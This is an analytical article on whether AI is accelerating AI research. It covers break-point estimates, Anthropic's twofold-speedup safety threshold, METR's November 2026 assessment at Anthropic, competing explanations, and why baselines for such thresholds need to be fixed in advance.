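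Even the number of releases can affect the result. If companies start releasing a model every month instead of every three months, a chart with one point per model gives the recent period more weight. Epoch AI repeated its analysis with scores filled in for every day between releases, among other variations, and its main conclusions didn't change.

### One break, and how sure we can be of it

Ho and colleagues estimated a break date from the data and got April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. Epoch AI reports this as a rise from about 8 to about 15.5 points a year on the public scale. The growth rate of METR's time horizon rose by a similar ratio, 1.75, as the doubling time fell from seven months to four.

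The estimated break comes five months before September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model on METR's chart. If reasoning models caused the speed-up, the estimated date must be too early, which is quite possible because the estimate relies on so few record-setting systems.

Ho and colleagues tested how often their method falsely detects acceleration by generating artificial benchmark scores from imaginary systems. When ability suddenly began to grow twice as fast, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. When there was no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. If the chance of a real doubling were one in five beforehand and the method always caught real ones, a positive result would raise that chance only to about 40%. They recommend treating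 a positive result as a reason to investigate further. The evidence for the 2024 break is stronger than a positive result alone, because the break also appears in Epoch AI's test on unseen data and in METR's horizons.

A sudden jump in ability can also look like a change of speed. Suppose AI gains 10 points a year on some scale, jumps by 5 points, and then continues at 10 points a year. A broken line can't include a jump, so fitting one to these scores makes its second part too steep. If that part starts from the old trend and the later scores are evenly spread, its slope one year after the jump is 17.5 points a year, which looks like a speed-up of 1.75 times. After three years the slope falls to 12.5. An estimate made soon after a jump is therefore much too high, and only more time or a curve that allows for jumps will correct it.

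### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has tied a safety rule to the slope ratio. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the rule's two conditions, as of the July 2026 version of the company's policy. Overall capabilities must be improving, or be expected to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

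A ratio suits this purpose because it doesn't depend on the units of the index and can be right even when the gap between benchmarks and actual work grows with ability. But a few recent models can change it a lot. In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend of earlier models on Anthropic's internal index, which put it more than four months ahead of a trend rising by about 15.7 points a year. With the break date set at Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, the slope rose to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.3.

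A ratio based on two months of data is very unreliable. An error of two points in Mythos Preview's score would change a two-month slope by 12 points a year, but a one-year slope by only 2. Claude Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the trend, or about three weeks ahead. If all of Anthropic's development had become four times as fast, Opus 4.7 should have been well above the line too. The two results look more like a jump for one unusually strong model than a lasting change of speed, although a difference of 1.0 point is weak evidence by itself.

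By summer there were more models, and the estimates were close to the threshold. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below a factor of two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it still considered it plausible that the overall speedup had exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

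No method described here is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has now crossed it. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

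### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR published the most detailed study of the question on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency and computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys and records of the company's spending on running agents. Anthropic did not pay METR but provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

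METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on the company's internal index since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, this means the models progressed as much in the last year as they did between October 2023 and October 2025.

The interval covers only one way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Drawing also on evidence it couldn't publish, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic would have passed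 the safety threshold long ago if the figure were 3, but would still be some way from it if the figure were 1.3.

METR attributes most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but calls this share substantially uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, then on the simplest reading AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and other causes for 0.18. Without AI's help, Anthropic would then be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

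The interviews and surveys are consistent with a doubling in the rate of progress but can't establish one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Doubling the rate of progress is a far smaller effect than a twelvefold increase in productivity. This may be because people overestimate how much AI helps them, as the programmers in METR's first trial did, or because they are much faster at work that wasn't holding up progress. METR also found that AI was mainly speeding up human researchers and couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

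METR saw no bottleneck in computing power, data or ideas that was likely to stop further progress within 12 months. But it isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. That uncertainty matters to anyone who projects the acceleration itself into the future. Cotra writes in a subtitle that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would follow within a year if the acceleration compounded. The slope ratios measured so far don't show whether it will, because each compares only two periods, and it takes a third to find out whether the speed keeps rising.

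Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster and add to the danger.

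That is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but the public then has to rely on METR's judgment for everything beyond the index. Bot Mutiny also reports that one member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic during or before the project and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

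METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The index focuses on tasks that are easy to check, and METR is less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader and less clearly specified work. But the index has also sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to the maximum, which makes the newest scores less certain.

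### Other explanations

The public evidence also fits several explanations in which AI matters less.

One explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the public ECI by company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and have kept roughly the same pace since. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025. If Anthropic's speedup had come on top of OpenAI's, the industry's best score should have sped up twice, but it has not. So Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning about a year later than OpenAI.

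OpenAI's slope is the nearest thing to a comparison group. Nobody attributed its doubling in 2024 to AI's help with research, because agents were then too weak, so a new training method alone can cause a doubling. OpenAI's researchers now use agents heavily too. If their help were enough to double the rate of progress, OpenAI's index should eventually bend upwards a second time. The public scores don't yet show a second bend, but this is only weak evidence against such an effect, because the scores cover only released models and most of the increase in agent use is only a few months old.

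METR's lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers fits the catching-up explanation, but METR says the ratio could also be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than those of other companies. If Anthropic was catching up by adopting a method that OpenAI already had, its new slope should stay about where it is, as OpenAI's did. If AI is instead increasingly speeding up its own development, the slope should keep getting steeper, first at Anthropic and then elsewhere.

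Larger inputs could also explain the change. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, didn't cause it. Training compute can still be growing very quickly, but as long as it grows by the same factor each year, it adds about the same amount to the slope before and after the break, so it doesn't explain the increase. The remaining candidates are staff, experiments, and spending on training tasks, any of which could have grown faster than before. Anthropic also withdrew from a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, so METR couldn't report whether that division had changed.

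The baseline may also have been unusually slow, as METR acknowledges. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent slope on METR's chart at 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier slope of about 15. If Anthropic's normal pace before AI's help had been 18, the ratio would be 1.6, and at 20 it would be under 1.5. The safety threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, which should protect against a slow baseline. But someone still has to decide how long a rate must last to count as sustained.

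Unreleased models also affect the estimate. METR's chart includes three, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. They raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published shortly before. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that with public models alone one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. The unreleased models rule out that simple version of events.

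There may have been both a jump and an acceleration. dprkay, who redrew METR's chart in several ways, found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the points well. If so, the acceleration is real but smaller than 1.9, because fitting a line that can't include the jump makes the slope too steep.

Internal models should be included when measuring how fast Anthropic is progressing, since the company uses them for its own research months before anyone else can. But internal models from the earlier period should then be included too, and dated the same way. METR's chart has only one old unreleased model, from 2022. If Anthropic had strong unreleased models in 2024 that are missing from the chart, or if the chart dates old models by release and new ones by the end of training, recent progress will look faster than it was. The effect may be small, since two of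 the internal points share dates with public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which dprkay equates to three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found a similar ambiguity in METR's time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon was far above the old seven-month trend, but only slightly above the faster trend since 2024, and that gap was well within the margin of error. Its 80% horizon was on the faster trend or a little below it. The horizons up to February 2026 therefore support one speed-up in 2024 but don't show a second. The suite ran out of hard tasks soon afterwards.

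### Why the baseline has to stay fixed

If every company chooses its own index, break date and baseline, each can choose ones that put its ratio on the side of 2 it prefers. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose common minimum thresholds that outsiders could audit. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they try to base thresholds on expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage done. Automated AI research has no single route to harm, so for that risk they use the rate of progress. The procedure is to measure AI progress, establish a baseline trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. They argue that such a threshold covers what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each written into their policies, and companies could still set stricter ones.

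The baseline trend is the part most open to dispute. One way to keep it up to date is to compare each year with the one before. The next table does this for an imaginary company whose progress speeds up by about a third every year.

| Year | Points gained | Ratio to the previous year | Ratio to year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | | |
| 2 | 20 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 27 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 36 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
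| 5 | 48 | 1.3 | 3.2 |

By year 5 the company is progressing more than three times as fast as at the start, but it would never cross a threshold of twice the previous year's rate. A single sudden doubling would cross it only once, because a year later the faster rate would have become the baseline.

The result also depends on which period is used as the fixed baseline. The ECI's best scores rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 afterwards, so reaching a ratio of 2 requires about 16 points a year with the earlier baseline and 31 with the later one. The industry as a whole had nearly reached the lower threshold by 2025 through reasoning models, before AI was doing much of the research. A company that chooses the baseline after seeing its latest scores can choose the one that gives the result it wants, so it has to commit beforehand to the dates, the index and the rule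 for including unreleased models.
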